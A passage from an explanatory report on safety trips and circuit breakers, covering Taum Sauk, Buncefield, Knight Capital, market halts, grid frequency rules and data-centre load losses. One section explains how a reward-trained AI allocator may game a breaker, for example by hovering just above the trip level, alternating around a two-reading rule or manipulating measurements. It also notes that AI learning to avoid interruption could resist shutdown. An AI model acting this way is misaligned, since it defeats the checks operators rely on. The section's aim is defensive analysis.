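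That allowance would have been enough if the sensors had not moved. But on December 13, a separate gauge at the power station showed a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors. The gauge was reliable only when the pumps were off, so it could not have controlled them. Comparing the two readings each day after pumping stopped would still have revealed the error.

The backup was a pair of probes near the top of the wall that completed an electrical circuit when wet. At first, either probe could stop the pumps. In December 2004 the company changed the program so that both had to stay wet for 60 seconds. At some point it also raised the probes.

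| Taum Sauk upper reservoir | Height above sea level (feet) |
|---|---|
| Backup probes in November 2004 | 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Backup probes after the failure | 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 |
| Highest water level on December 14, estimated | 1,597.4 to 1,597.6 |
| Top of the wall beside the probes | 1,598.0 |

The probes were still below the top of the wall beside them, but the dam had settled unevenly, and 33 sections of the wall were lower than the upper probe. Water would pour over those sections before it could wet both probes.

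At 4:39 a.m. the program stopped one pump. At 5:15 an operator stopped the other by hand, when the instruments showed 1,593.7 feet, just below the automatic setting. By then water was already flowing over the wall. The dam broke at about the same time, and the reservoir emptied through a state park and campground in about 25 minutes.

The heights of the probes mattered more than the change from one-of-two to two-of-two voting. With one pump running, the water rose a foot every 15 minutes, so the 60-second delay let it rise less than an inch. If the probes had stayed at their original heights, the new logic would have stopped the pump when the water was about nine inches below the lowest point of the wall. With the probes at their final heights, even one-of-two voting would have stopped the pump only after the water had started to overflow.

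Hendron and colleagues found no record of when or why the company raised the probes. In an e-mail from October 2005, an employee recalled choosing the levels so that waves "wouldn't cause nuisance trips", though the 60-second delay should already have prevented most of those. The company also had a commercial reason to keep the reservoir full, because every foot of water meant profitable electricity, and nobody was on site at night to watch the level, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. State police investigators concluded that employees had effectively disabled the backup, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007).

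Calculating back from a physical limit would not have prevented the failure at Taum Sauk, because the company had the wrong limit. Hendron and colleagues say that the people who made key design decisions did not know the height of the wall's lowest point to within a foot.

### A missing padlock at Buncefield

Three days before the Taum Sauk failure, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank was filling, according to *Buncefield* (2011), the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards. Three alarms relied on the same gauge, so none sounded.

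A separate switch higher up should have closed the valves automatically. It had a lever for testing, and a padlock to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. After a test, the unlocked lever could stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned other depots about the same danger.

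The tank began to overflow at 5:37. About 24 minutes later, after over 250,000 litres had escaped, the vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since August 31, or about once a week. Each time, the switch was the only automatic protection left. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that the gauge system could also raise an alarm when the level did not move as planned, but nobody had set up this alarm correctly for the tank that night.

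Although the gauge and the switch were separate devices, the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers had failed to follow up on faults in both. Simply multiplying the two failure probabilities would have ignored these connections and given a risk close to zero. The formula $\lambda T/2$ covers only random hardware faults, not mistakes such as leaving off a padlock or setting a probe at the wrong height. Such mistakes disabled the backup at both Taum Sauk and Buncefield.

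### Warnings without a halt at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital had plenty of warnings but no automatic mechanism to stop the program that was losing its money. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how a technician failed to copy new software to one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. Old code on that server kept sending orders even after it had bought or sold the shares that customers wanted. Within about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

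From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

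Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, so no person could have enforced a $2 million limit. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. A breaker that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have stopped the program without anyone having to find the cause.

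### Why operators bypass a breaker

Every false trip interrupts work, and every restart is another opportunity for mistakes. Ye warns that frequent false trips make operators distrust a breaker, and that they may then bypass it temporarily or permanently. This is plausible, but Ye gives no figures for how often it happens. Accidents show that sites can run without protection for a long time. At Buncefield, a busy petrol tank operated without a working switch for at least nine months. In 2004, the tank that later overflowed stayed in use for about three months after staff knew that its previous switch had failed. Those gaps came from neglected repairs rather than annoyance at false trips. Taum Sauk is a better example of that annoyance.

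Bypassing a breaker can easily become the main reason it fails. Suppose staff at the hypothetical utility switch the breaker off for eight hours after each of its 55 false trips a year. It would be off for 440 hours, or 5% of the time, more than five times the 0.9% from hidden faults. The real effect would probably be worse, because false trips and emergencies are both most common when demand is high.

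Operators can also weaken a breaker without switching it off, by moving the threshold, lengthening the delay or requiring more sensors to agree. AmerenUE did the equivalent of all three to its backup. Each change can look like routine maintenance, so the utility should recalculate the breaker's performance after every one. It could also make a bypass expire after a few hours and allocate by the timetable until the breaker is back on. If staff still bypass the breaker regularly, the utility has underestimated how much harm a false trip does and should recalculate the threshold.

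### What tests can establish

A proof test is only as good as its coverage. Suppose a yearly test detects 90% of dangerous faults and the rest stay hidden for ten years. The average PFD over those ten years is

$$0.9 \times \frac{\lambda T}{2} + 0.1 \times \frac{\lambda\,(10T)}{2} \approx 0.017$$

which is nearly double the figure for a perfect test. The Taum Sauk probes passed their tests in autumn 2004, when engineers immersed them in the reservoir and confirmed that they sent the signal to stop the pumps. The probes and their relays also worked in tests after the accident. Dipping them in a bucket of water every month would therefore have produced a perfect record. A useful test would have included a survey of the wall.

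The test should also check that the equipment responds. Investigators at Taum Sauk found a programming error, made three months before the failure, that prevented the backup probes from stopping one of the pumps. The error did not affect the failure, because the probes sent no signal at all. Checking that both pumps stopped would have revealed the error, which a test of the probes alone would have missed.

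Testing a breaker can disable it, as a test at Buncefield did to a switch there. If one test in 200 leaves the breaker disabled until the next test, this adds 0.005 to the PFD, however often the utility tests. Staff should therefore finish each test by confirming that the breaker is back in service. They should also take operators' doubts seriously. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, maintenance tests at Buncefield indicated that the switch worked, while operating staff said it did not.

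One utility's tests can't confirm a failure rate as low as the one assumed here. By the rule of three, the utility would need about 170 yearly tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. Such figures have to come from data on many identical devices.

Engineers can get evidence faster through *fault injection*, which means deliberately feeding the breaker bad data or instructions, such as a frozen tank reading, a sensor that drifts by an inch a day, or an order to stop every pump. They can test a software breaker on thousands of these cases overnight in a simulator, but only for faults they have thought of. Knight left a similar gap when it reviewed its controls before its 2012 loss. It listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned.

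In a *log-only trial*, the breaker runs on live data and records when it would have tripped, but leaves the allocator in control. This is a good way to measure false trips because staff can see what happened next. Once trips take effect, it is harder to tell whether the tank would have recovered anyway. If the hypothetical utility logged 14 false trips in a three-month trial, the 95% range for the yearly rate would be about 31 to 94, which is precise enough to show whether operators could tolerate the breaker.

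The same trial would reveal little about missed trips, because the utility expects only about two dangerous hours in three months, and perhaps none in winter. It also wouldn't test the relay or the fallback, because neither has to operate. The utility should also set an end date in advance, because until trips take effect it would, like Knight, have a record of the problem but no means of stopping it.

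## How people and learning systems behave as a threshold approaches

A log-only trial can't show how people will behave once trips take effect. If the hypothetical utility's breaker cuts off the farms when the tank falls to 1,000 cubic metres, a farmer who sees the level at 1,100 has a reason to irrigate immediately. The extra demand drains the tank faster and brings the cut closer. Economists have studied the same problem on stock exchanges and call it the *magnet effect*. Traders who expect a halt sell before it, and their selling pushes prices towards the level that triggers the halt. The exchanges' breakers follow fixed rules and don't use machine learning.

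### Why traders sell before a halt

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the effect mathematically. An earlier version with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) works through the effect with numbers.

The model has one stock, which makes a single payment at the end of the trading day, and two groups of investors. Group A judges the stock's prospects correctly, while Group B underestimates the payment's growth over the day by two percentage points. Because they disagree, A borrows money from B to buy more stock, and both groups adjust their holdings as news arrives.

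Without a breaker, the price is a weighted average of the two groups' valuations, $S_A$ and $S_B$, where the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ are their shares of total wealth:

$$S = \left(\frac{w_A}{S_A} + \frac{w_B}{S_B}\right)^{-1}$$

If A owns 90% of the wealth and values the stock at 100, while B values it at 98, the price is 99.8.

The breaker closes the market for the rest of the day if the price falls by 5%. After that, A can't sell, however bad the news gets, so any debt could ruin A. Investors in the model avoid ruin at all costs, so A sells enough stock to repay all its debt before the market closes. The only possible buyer is B, the pessimist, who will put all its wealth into the stock only at its own valuation. The price at closure therefore has to match B's valuation, even though B owns only a tenth of the wealth.

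Both groups can see this coming, so the price starts to move towards B's valuation well before the threshold. Bad news then lowers the price both because the stock is worth less and because a closure is more likely. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility (the typical size of price movements, expressed as a daily rate) reaches 6% at the threshold, about twice what it would be without the breaker. A 1% fall in the stock's underlying value lowers the price by about 2%. Three quarters of the way through, volatility at the threshold is only 4.5%, because a closure would not last as long.

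Higher volatility makes a trip more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose the price is 1% above the threshold and volatility over the next half hour is $\sigma$ per cent. If $\sigma$ is constant, the probability of reaching the threshold in that time is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a trading day of six and a half hours, a daily volatility of 3% makes $\sigma$ about 0.83, and the probability is 23%. A daily volatility of 4.5% raises it to 42%.

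A threshold closer to the normal price makes very large daily price swings rarer but makes prices more volatile within the day. Chen and colleagues warn that data from before a breaker existed can make trips look much rarer than they will be, so regulators may choose a threshold that is too tight. A utility that sets its threshold from a log-only trial could make the same mistake.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that A must repay all its debt. In another version of the model, the stock's value moves in 500 steps a day, which limits how much A can lose during a closure and lets it keep some debt. The breaker still raises volatility in this version when A owns 30% or 60% of the wealth. At 90%, the share in the main example, the breaker lowers volatility and raises prices.

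A halt blocks useful trades, such as selling a risk to somebody better able to bear it, but it also stops people from betting on mistaken beliefs. According to the 2024 article, a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on which kind of trading matters more. In the 2017 example, the breaker reduced the correct investors' average share of wealth at the end of the day from 90.43% to 90.36%, because the pessimists had less time to lose money.

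The researchers then tested the model on E-mini S&P 500 futures, heavily traded contracts that closely follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used individual transactions from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the market neared a threshold, trading volume rose, volatility rose faster and faster, and large falls became more likely relative to large rises. Measuring distance let the researchers use the many days on which the market approached a threshold without reaching it.

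The findings fit the model, but markets tend to be more volatile after a large fall even without a breaker. Markets Media's *FCA* (2017) reports that the UK's financial regulator found rising volume and volatility just before halts in individual shares in London, but these halts followed sudden, sharp falls that could explain both increases.

### China's four-day experiment

After a turbulent 2015, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 major Chinese stocks, fell 5% below the previous day's close. A 7% fall closed the market for the day.

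On January 4, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached the first level and, according to Chen and colleagues, fell to the second only seven minutes after the halt. The market recovered weakly over the next two days. On January 7 the index hit the 5% level at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. Trading resumed at 9:57, and about three minutes later the market closed for the day, after about 15 minutes of trading in total. The regulator suspended the breaker that day.

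The fall on January 4 was too fast to be an ordinary fluctuation. With a daily volatility of 3% and a four-hour trading day, the chance of falling from the first level to the second within seven minutes is less than one in 10,000. Even with a daily volatility of 6%, the chance is only about one in 25. Either fear of the approaching closure or bad news could explain the speed, and two days of trading provide very little evidence to distinguish between them.

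Studies of the episode disagree about the magnet effect. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists one analysis of the 2016 data that found the effect and another that did not. A third, by Wang, Xu and Zhang, used records of individual orders and found that the halts did not reduce selling pressure or slow the fall in prices, and that they appeared to cause a magnet effect in individual stocks. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

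Critics in China argued that the thresholds were too low and too close together. Chen similarly said in his interview with Vereckey that a highly volatile market needs a wider band. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution with a volatility of 3%, the index will fall by 5% at some point on about one day in ten. At a volatility of 1%, this would happen less than once in a million days. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, but the comparison still holds. A threshold copied from a calm market can therefore trip often in a volatile one.

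### The US halts of March 2020

The US rules leave much more room between levels. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The halts apply to shares, options and futures together, as Cboe's *US Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ* explains, so traders can't avoid a halt by moving between these markets.

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US stock index reached the first circuit-breaker level four times in ten days but never reached the second. The second level was six percentage points below the first, compared with two in China. The wider gap may have reduced the incentive to sell as soon as trading resumed.

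Prices fell steeply before these halts, and the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that the falls appeared to accelerate towards the threshold, as the magnet effect predicts. Research on what happened after the halts is more favourable to the breaker. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a World Federation of Exchanges announcement reproduced on DerivSource, describes a study of the four halts that used detailed trading data. The study found that, on average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. The federation represents the exchanges that run the breakers, so it has an interest in the result. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) also concludes that the halts helped to stabilise markets, although they made trading conditions worse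 at first.

Researchers can't tell from this what would have happened without the halts, because prices often settle after a very steep fall and there was no US market that kept trading in March 2020 to compare against. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without a pause.

### The case for halting

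A halt gives traders time to check the news and withdraw orders they no longer want. It can also prevent a run. In the model of *Circuit breakers and market runs* (2024), investors fear that they will all need cash later and that the last to sell will get the worst price. Some therefore sell early to get ahead of the others, which is wasteful if the need for cash never arises. A halt would prevent this waste, but it would also block people who need cash now, and a regulator may not be able to tell the two groups apart.

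Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending a share may not improve trading in that share, but helps stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when the market is falling. This would be like a utility isolating a district with a burst main to keep up the pressure elsewhere.

Studies do not consistently find the magnet effect. Of the 33 empirical studies that Sifat and Mohamad tabulate, 21 found it and 12 did not. Only two of the five studies on futures found it, possibly because traders can often replace a halted futures contract with a similar one, so they lose less when it stops trading.

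Some researchers have found the opposite, a *repellent effect*, in which prices move away from the threshold. Brogaard and Roshak compared 2,000 large US stocks before and after new trading limits in 2010 and found that well-informed traders held back near the limit to avoid triggering it. Counting studies can't settle the question, because many are weak. Twelve of the 33 used only end-of-day prices, which can't show what happened in the minutes before a halt, and most had no good way to estimate what would have happened without the breaker.

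### Triggering on volatility instead of price

A price threshold triggers a trading halt whether the fall comes from panic or from a sensible response to bad news. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) proposes halting trade when volatility reaches a set level instead. In the paper's model, investors' expectations of a halt pull the price toward a price threshold, and using a volatility threshold reduces this effect.

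With a volatility trigger, a steady fall could continue without a halt, so traders would have less reason to sell just because the price was nearing a particular number. But a rush to sell also raises volatility, and traders who could see volatility nearing its limit might still hurry to sell. This is a reason to expect the change to weaken the magnet effect without removing it, though so far only a model supports the proposal.

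The futures exchange CME Group already uses something similar. In October 2020, it widened its overnight limits on S&P 500 products from 5% to 7% and added a 3.5% "dynamic" breaker, which compares the price with recent prices instead of the previous day's. The dynamic breaker is closer to a rate-of-change trigger than to a volatility trigger. It would stop a sudden plunge but could allow a larger fall over several hours.

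At a utility, a rate trigger could detect a burst main without being tripped by a planned overnight drawdown. The utility would still need a trigger on the level, because a tank that empties slowly also leaves the hospital without water. Chen's broader advice to look for direct signs of malfunction, as well as at the price, is easier to apply at a utility than at an exchange, because a utility can meter each user but an exchange can't measure panic.

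### Drawing more before a restriction

The evidence that people rush to use water or power before a restriction is much thinner than the evidence from markets. Households fill baths and buckets before an announced shut-off, and people with batteries charge them before a scheduled power cut. These precautions are sensible for each household, but the combined demand can be large. If 5,000 households each fill a 150-litre bath, they draw 750 cubic metres, a quarter of the hypothetical utility's tank. Publicity about a shortage can also persuade people to use less, as in the repellent effect, so it is uncertain whether total use would rise or fall.

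Suppose the tank holds 1,500 cubic metres and is losing 100 an hour, but demand will drop in four hours. The level would fall no lower than 1,100, so the breaker would not trip. Now suppose the farmers can see the level online and know that their supply stops at 1,000. They bring forward tomorrow's irrigation and draw an extra 300 an hour. The tank then loses 400 an hour, and the breaker trips after an hour and a quarter.

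The consequences depend on what the breaker does next. If it closes the farms' valves within minutes, the rush ends and the hospital still has plenty of water. The farms will also need less tomorrow because some of the water is already in the soil. If the breaker only starts more pumps, the threshold is too low, because it was high enough only for the drain rate before anyone reacted to it. The calculation from a physical limit allowed two hours for the next reading and for the pumps to take effect. At 400 an hour, the tank would fall to 200 by then, half of what the hospital needs.

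Water and power systems lack several features of markets. A trader can sell an entire holding in seconds without storing anything, but a household can take only as much water as its containers will hold, and electricity is even harder to store. Users also don't have to repay loans before the valves close, whereas that obligation forces investors to sell in the model of Chen and colleagues. Most people don't watch the tank level. However, drawing water lowers the tank directly, so a rush brings the trip closer even if it changes nobody's opinion.

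How the utility shares out cuts may create the strongest incentive to rush. If it limits every farm to 80% of last month's use, a farm that needs 100 cubic metres a day can keep its full supply by using 125 a day in the month before. The utility could avoid this by basing the limits on a period before anyone expected a shortage. It could also guarantee each user a minimum amount, so that farmers who are sure of getting some water later have less reason to take as much as they can now.

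### Training an allocator with the breaker present

An AI allocator doesn't need to fear a cut to change its behaviour near a threshold. Training only has to reward it for doing so. If the utility deducts points for each trip, the AI may learn to stay just clear of the line, which reduces the number of trips without adding much to the reserve of water. (It may also learn to manipulate the measurement, as with the closed outlet valve described earlier.)

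Suppose the AI saves money by letting the tank run down once a day before refilling it with cheap electricity. It aims for a low point of $m$ cubic metres above the trip level, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 50 cubic metres. Each cubic metre by which it lowers $m$ saves an amount $s$, and each trip costs it a penalty $K$. With normally distributed errors, the AI gets the best average score when the saving from one more cubic metre equals the added expected penalty:

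$$s = \frac{K}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. If $K$ is 10,000 times $s$, the best $m$ is 148 cubic metres, and the breaker trips about once in 21 months. If the utility increases the penalty tenfold, the breaker trips about one-twelfth as often, or once in 21 years, but $m$ rises only to 183 cubic metres. The extra 35 cubic metres would cover a deficit of 250 cubic metres an hour for about eight minutes.

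The trip record would improve greatly, but the town would be almost as exposed as before. If the breaker failed at the low point during such a deficit, staff would have about three hours before the hospital lost pressure. They would have more than six if the AI had kept 2,000 cubic metres in the tank.

Other trip rules have their own loopholes. If the breaker waits for two low readings in a row, the AI could let the tank fall to 990, raise it to 1,010 for the next reading and then let it fall again. This pattern would never trip the breaker, even though the tank would spend half its time below the threshold.

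Leaving out the penalty doesn't fully solve the problem, because a trip also changes what the AI experiences next. Theorists of reinforcement learning have asked when a program can be interrupted repeatedly and still learn to behave as if the interruptions did not exist. The answer depends on how it estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and reaching a new situation $s'$, two common methods move the estimate towards different targets:

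$$\text{on-policy: } r + Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{off-policy: } r + \max_{a} Q(s',a)$$

An on-policy method uses $a'$, the action that actually comes next, even if the breaker imposed it. An off-policy method uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the breaker allowed it. (Both formulas omit the usual discount on later rewards.)

For example, running the tank low might save 10 points but trip the breaker half the time, after which the fallback's pumping costs 10. Keeping more water in the tank saves 6 points and never causes a trip. The on-policy estimate for running low is

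$$10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 5$$

so the AI learns to keep more water. An off-policy method that starts with an estimate of zero for carrying on below the line never gets to correct it, because the breaker always takes over there. Its estimate for running low stays at 10, and the AI keeps causing trips.

Theorists who study shutdown buttons generally want the off-policy result, in which the program is indifferent to interruptions, because a program that learns to avoid them might learn to prevent people from stopping it. At the utility, indifference to trips would remove one incentive to evade the breaker. But the AI would also fail to learn that a low tank is dangerous unless its score includes the danger itself, such as the hospital losing pressure.

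Proofs that interruptions leave a program's final behaviour unchanged rely on strong assumptions. The program must face a limited number of situations, observe them fully, and keep trying every action in each one. Interruptions must leave it enough opportunities to do so, and they may change its actions but not its sensor readings or score. A breaker that steps in every time the tank reaches 1,000 cubic metres violates these assumptions because the program can't keep trying every action at that level. The proofs also describe behaviour after unlimited learning, and they don't generally cover the large neural networks that a utility might use.

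Records from normal operation can be misleading for a related reason. Suppose the utility retrains its AI on a year in which the tank fell to the trip level 20 times and the fallback refilled it each time. If the data doesn't show whether the AI or the fallback was in control, low tanks will appear to recover reliably on their own. Traders may also become complacent. Sifat and Mohamad cite the argument that traders have less reason to watch prices if they expect a halt to alert them.

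The utility can safely expose the AI to an empty tank in a simulator with the breaker switched off. It should score the AI on users' unmet demand and label every hour when the fallback was in control. To check whether the AI has learned to use the trip level as a target, the utility can raise the simulated trip level from 1,000 to 1,200 cubic metres and retrain the AI. If the AI's usual low point also rises by about 200 cubic metres, the breaker determines how much water the AI keeps in reserve.

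## When many breakers share the same setting

The hypothetical utility has only one tank. On a shared grid, thousands of breakers may monitor the same frequency or voltage and trip at the same value, and together they can do more harm than the disturbance that tripped them. Grid engineers have seen this problem with solar panels and data centres. In both cases, the protective devices follow fixed rules and use no machine learning.

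### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

Until 2011, solar installations on Germany's low-voltage networks had to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule made sense for a single installation. An abnormal frequency can mean that a neighbourhood has lost its link to the main grid, and panels that keep supplying it with power endanger anyone who believes the wires are dead. A frequency above 50 hertz also means that supply exceeds demand, so switching off one installation slightly reduces the excess.

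But frequency is nearly the same across the whole grid, so all the installations would have reached the limit at about the same time. *Grid-related ancillary services*, an explanation by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that about 9 gigawatts of solar capacity could have switched off. The European grid's balancing reserve can counter a loss of up to 3 gigawatts, so a modest surplus of power would have become a large shortage almost at once.

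ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by the association of European grid operators, simulated what could follow. The simulation started on a sunny day with low demand and the frequency already at 50.1 hertz, then removed 2 gigawatts of demand, roughly the effect of losing an export cable to Britain. When the frequency passed 50.2 hertz, 6.3 gigawatts of small generators switched off. The frequency then fell past the lower limits of other small generators, and at 49.5 hertz more than 5 additional gigawatts switched off. The cascade ended in automatic load shedding.

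That simulation assumed Germany and Italy had finished changing the settings on their older installations. Before those changes, the first stage of load shedding would not have been enough to stop a collapse at times of high solar and wind output. The starting frequency was unusual but realistic, since the frequency was around 50.1 hertz at midday on May 4, 2012, during normal operation. Starting from exactly 50 hertz, the same loss of demand carried practically no risk.

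New installations have followed different rules since April 2011, but most older ones needed a site visit. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by network operators and the solar industry, counted about 315,000 installations above 10 kilowatts that needed new settings. It planned for 8,500 to 11,000 changes a month over about three years, costing €65 million to €175 million in total, or roughly €200 to €560 per installation.

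The study proposed two remedies. In about a third of the retrofit, the inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid, would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. If the reduction were 40% for each hertz above 50.2, 9 gigawatts of solar would lose 0.36 gigawatts at 50.3 hertz instead of all 9. The remaining inverters would still switch off abruptly, but different types would do so at different frequencies.

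A similar danger existed at 49.5 hertz, where BMWi counted 27 gigawatts of wind, biomass and other plants that would disconnect. Disconnecting generators at that frequency worsens an existing shortage. The government also ordered new settings for about 21,000 of these plants.

Changing the settings in Germany and Italy did not solve the problem for the continent. ENTSO-E calculated that the grid could tolerate about 6 gigawatts of installed capacity with a limit of 50.2 hertz, but found in its inventory of 17 countries that 8.2 gigawatts would remain after the two programmes.

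### What staggered thresholds gain and cost

Suppose a grid has 9 gigawatts of solar and a reserve that can absorb a surplus or fill a shortage of up to 3 gigawatts. If the surplus exceeds 3 gigawatts, the frequency keeps rising until some generators switch off. The table compares switching off all the solar at 50.2 hertz with switching it off in nine groups of 1 gigawatt, at 50.2, 50.3 and so on up to 51.0 hertz.

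| Initial surplus | All 9 GW switch off at 50.2 Hz | Nine groups switch off in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 GW | Shortage of 5.5 GW, too large for the reserve | 1 GW switches off at 50.2 Hz, leaving a surplus of 2.5 GW |
| 5.5 GW | Shortage of 3.5 GW, too large for the reserve | 3 GW switch off by 50.4 Hz, leaving a surplus of 2.5 GW |
| 8.5 GW | Shortage of 0.5 GW, which the reserve can fill | 6 GW switch off by 50.7 Hz, leaving a surplus of 2.5 GW |

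Staggering prevents load shedding in the first two cases. In the third, the single threshold works better because it stops the frequency from rising above 50.2 hertz, while the staggered groups let it climb to 50.7. But a very large surplus is much rarer than a moderate one, so staggering is usually the better choice.

As with load shedding, a group can trip needlessly before the previous one has finished switching off. With steps of 0.1 hertz, this happens if the frequency rises by half a hertz per second and an inverter needs 0.2 seconds to switch off. Wider steps would avoid this but would let the frequency rise further. Staggering is also unfair to owners in the 50.2 hertz group, who lose income in every event, while those at 51.0 hertz hardly ever do. Panels with a higher limit may also take longer to detect that their neighbourhood has lost its connection to the grid.

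Resets need to be staggered too. ENTSO-E recommended that small generators wait until the frequency has stayed between 49.9 and 50.1 hertz for one to five minutes, and then add no more than 20% of their maximum power each minute. Even at that pace, 9 gigawatts of generators reconnecting together would add 1.8 gigawatts a minute.

### Six voltage dips in Virginia

Data centres can cause the opposite problem by removing demand all at once. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed in northern Virginia and left the line with a permanent short circuit. NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, reconstructs what happened next in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

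Like many power-line breakers, those on this line tried up to three times to reconnect automatically. Both ends reconnected together on the first attempt and separately on the second and third. Because the fault was permanent, each attempt caused another short circuit and cut nearby voltage to 25–40% of normal.

| Dip | What caused it | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) | Dips in the past minute |
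|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original fault | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | Both ends reconnect | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | End A reconnects | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | End B reconnects | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | End A reconnects | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | End B reconnects | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

The voltage was low for only about a third of a second in total. Data centres have batteries for such dips, and many can switch to battery power and back within seconds. But many sites also had a counter, a version of the counting rules used in other breakers. It typically moved the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand.

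At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, the grid lost about 1,260 megawatts of demand for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres, none of which the utility's equipment had disconnected.

The line's breakers cleared every fault correctly and the counters counted correctly, but the combination caused the loss. A counter set to trip on the fourth dip within a minute would still have taken its site off the grid, five seconds later. A counter set to trip on the fifth dip, or on three dips within 15 seconds, would not have tripped. The utility could also have waited more than a minute before the second round of attempts, although customers would then wait longer for the line to return when a fault had already cleared. NERC recommends that grid operators consider this kind of load loss when they set up automatic reclosing.

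The grid withstood the loss of demand. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage. NERC notes, however, that planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not of demand.

### A second wave in 2026

On February 17, 2025, about another 1,500 megawatts left the grid in the area served by the same utility, Dominion. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 megawatts left the grid. This was the largest event of its kind that PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, had experienced.

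*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes a timeline from Dominion in its preliminary findings. At 7:56 a.m., a wire pulled out of its fitting on a transmission line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. The line's breakers tried to reconnect it immediately, then again 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the line first opened, nearly the same schedule as in 2024.

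The first 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected 24 seconds after the fault began. This drop in demand raised the voltage, which according to PJM caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. The data centres in this second group had stayed connected through the low voltage but left when the voltage became too high. The two losses add up to slightly more than the net loss, which PJM measured at 3,779 megawatts across its region and Dominion measured at 3,869 megawatts in its own area.

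The reclosing times suggest that the three-dip counters caused the first wave, but the findings do not establish this. Wharton describes voltage ride-through performance as the likely cause. Dominion planned to complete a formal analysis of the line failure in September. In November, PJM (2026) put the loss at "nearly 3.9 GW" and said that its proposed ride-through rules would have reduced the effects if data centres had already followed them. This claim supports PJM's own proposal, although the mechanism is plausible.

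The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes; the standard allows 30. The customers reconnected within half an hour. But nobody had time to prevent the second wave by hand. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) had warned that such losses happen within seconds and leave little or no time to respond in real time.

### Why data centres leave so readily

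Data-centre owners have good reasons for sensitive settings. A voltage dip can interrupt the computers and the cooling that protects them. The batteries last only long enough to cover a brief disturbance or start a generator, so repeated dips give owners a reason to start the generator early. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for Amazon's data centres, says that switching to a battery costs the owner practically nothing, while losing a rack of computers is very expensive. When a data centre disconnects, most of the harm falls on everyone else connected to the grid.

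One owner could not have solved the problem alone. Keeping a 50-megawatt site connected on July 22 would have reduced the loss by just over 1%, and the owner would have accepted more risk to the site's equipment while neighbouring sites disconnected anyway.

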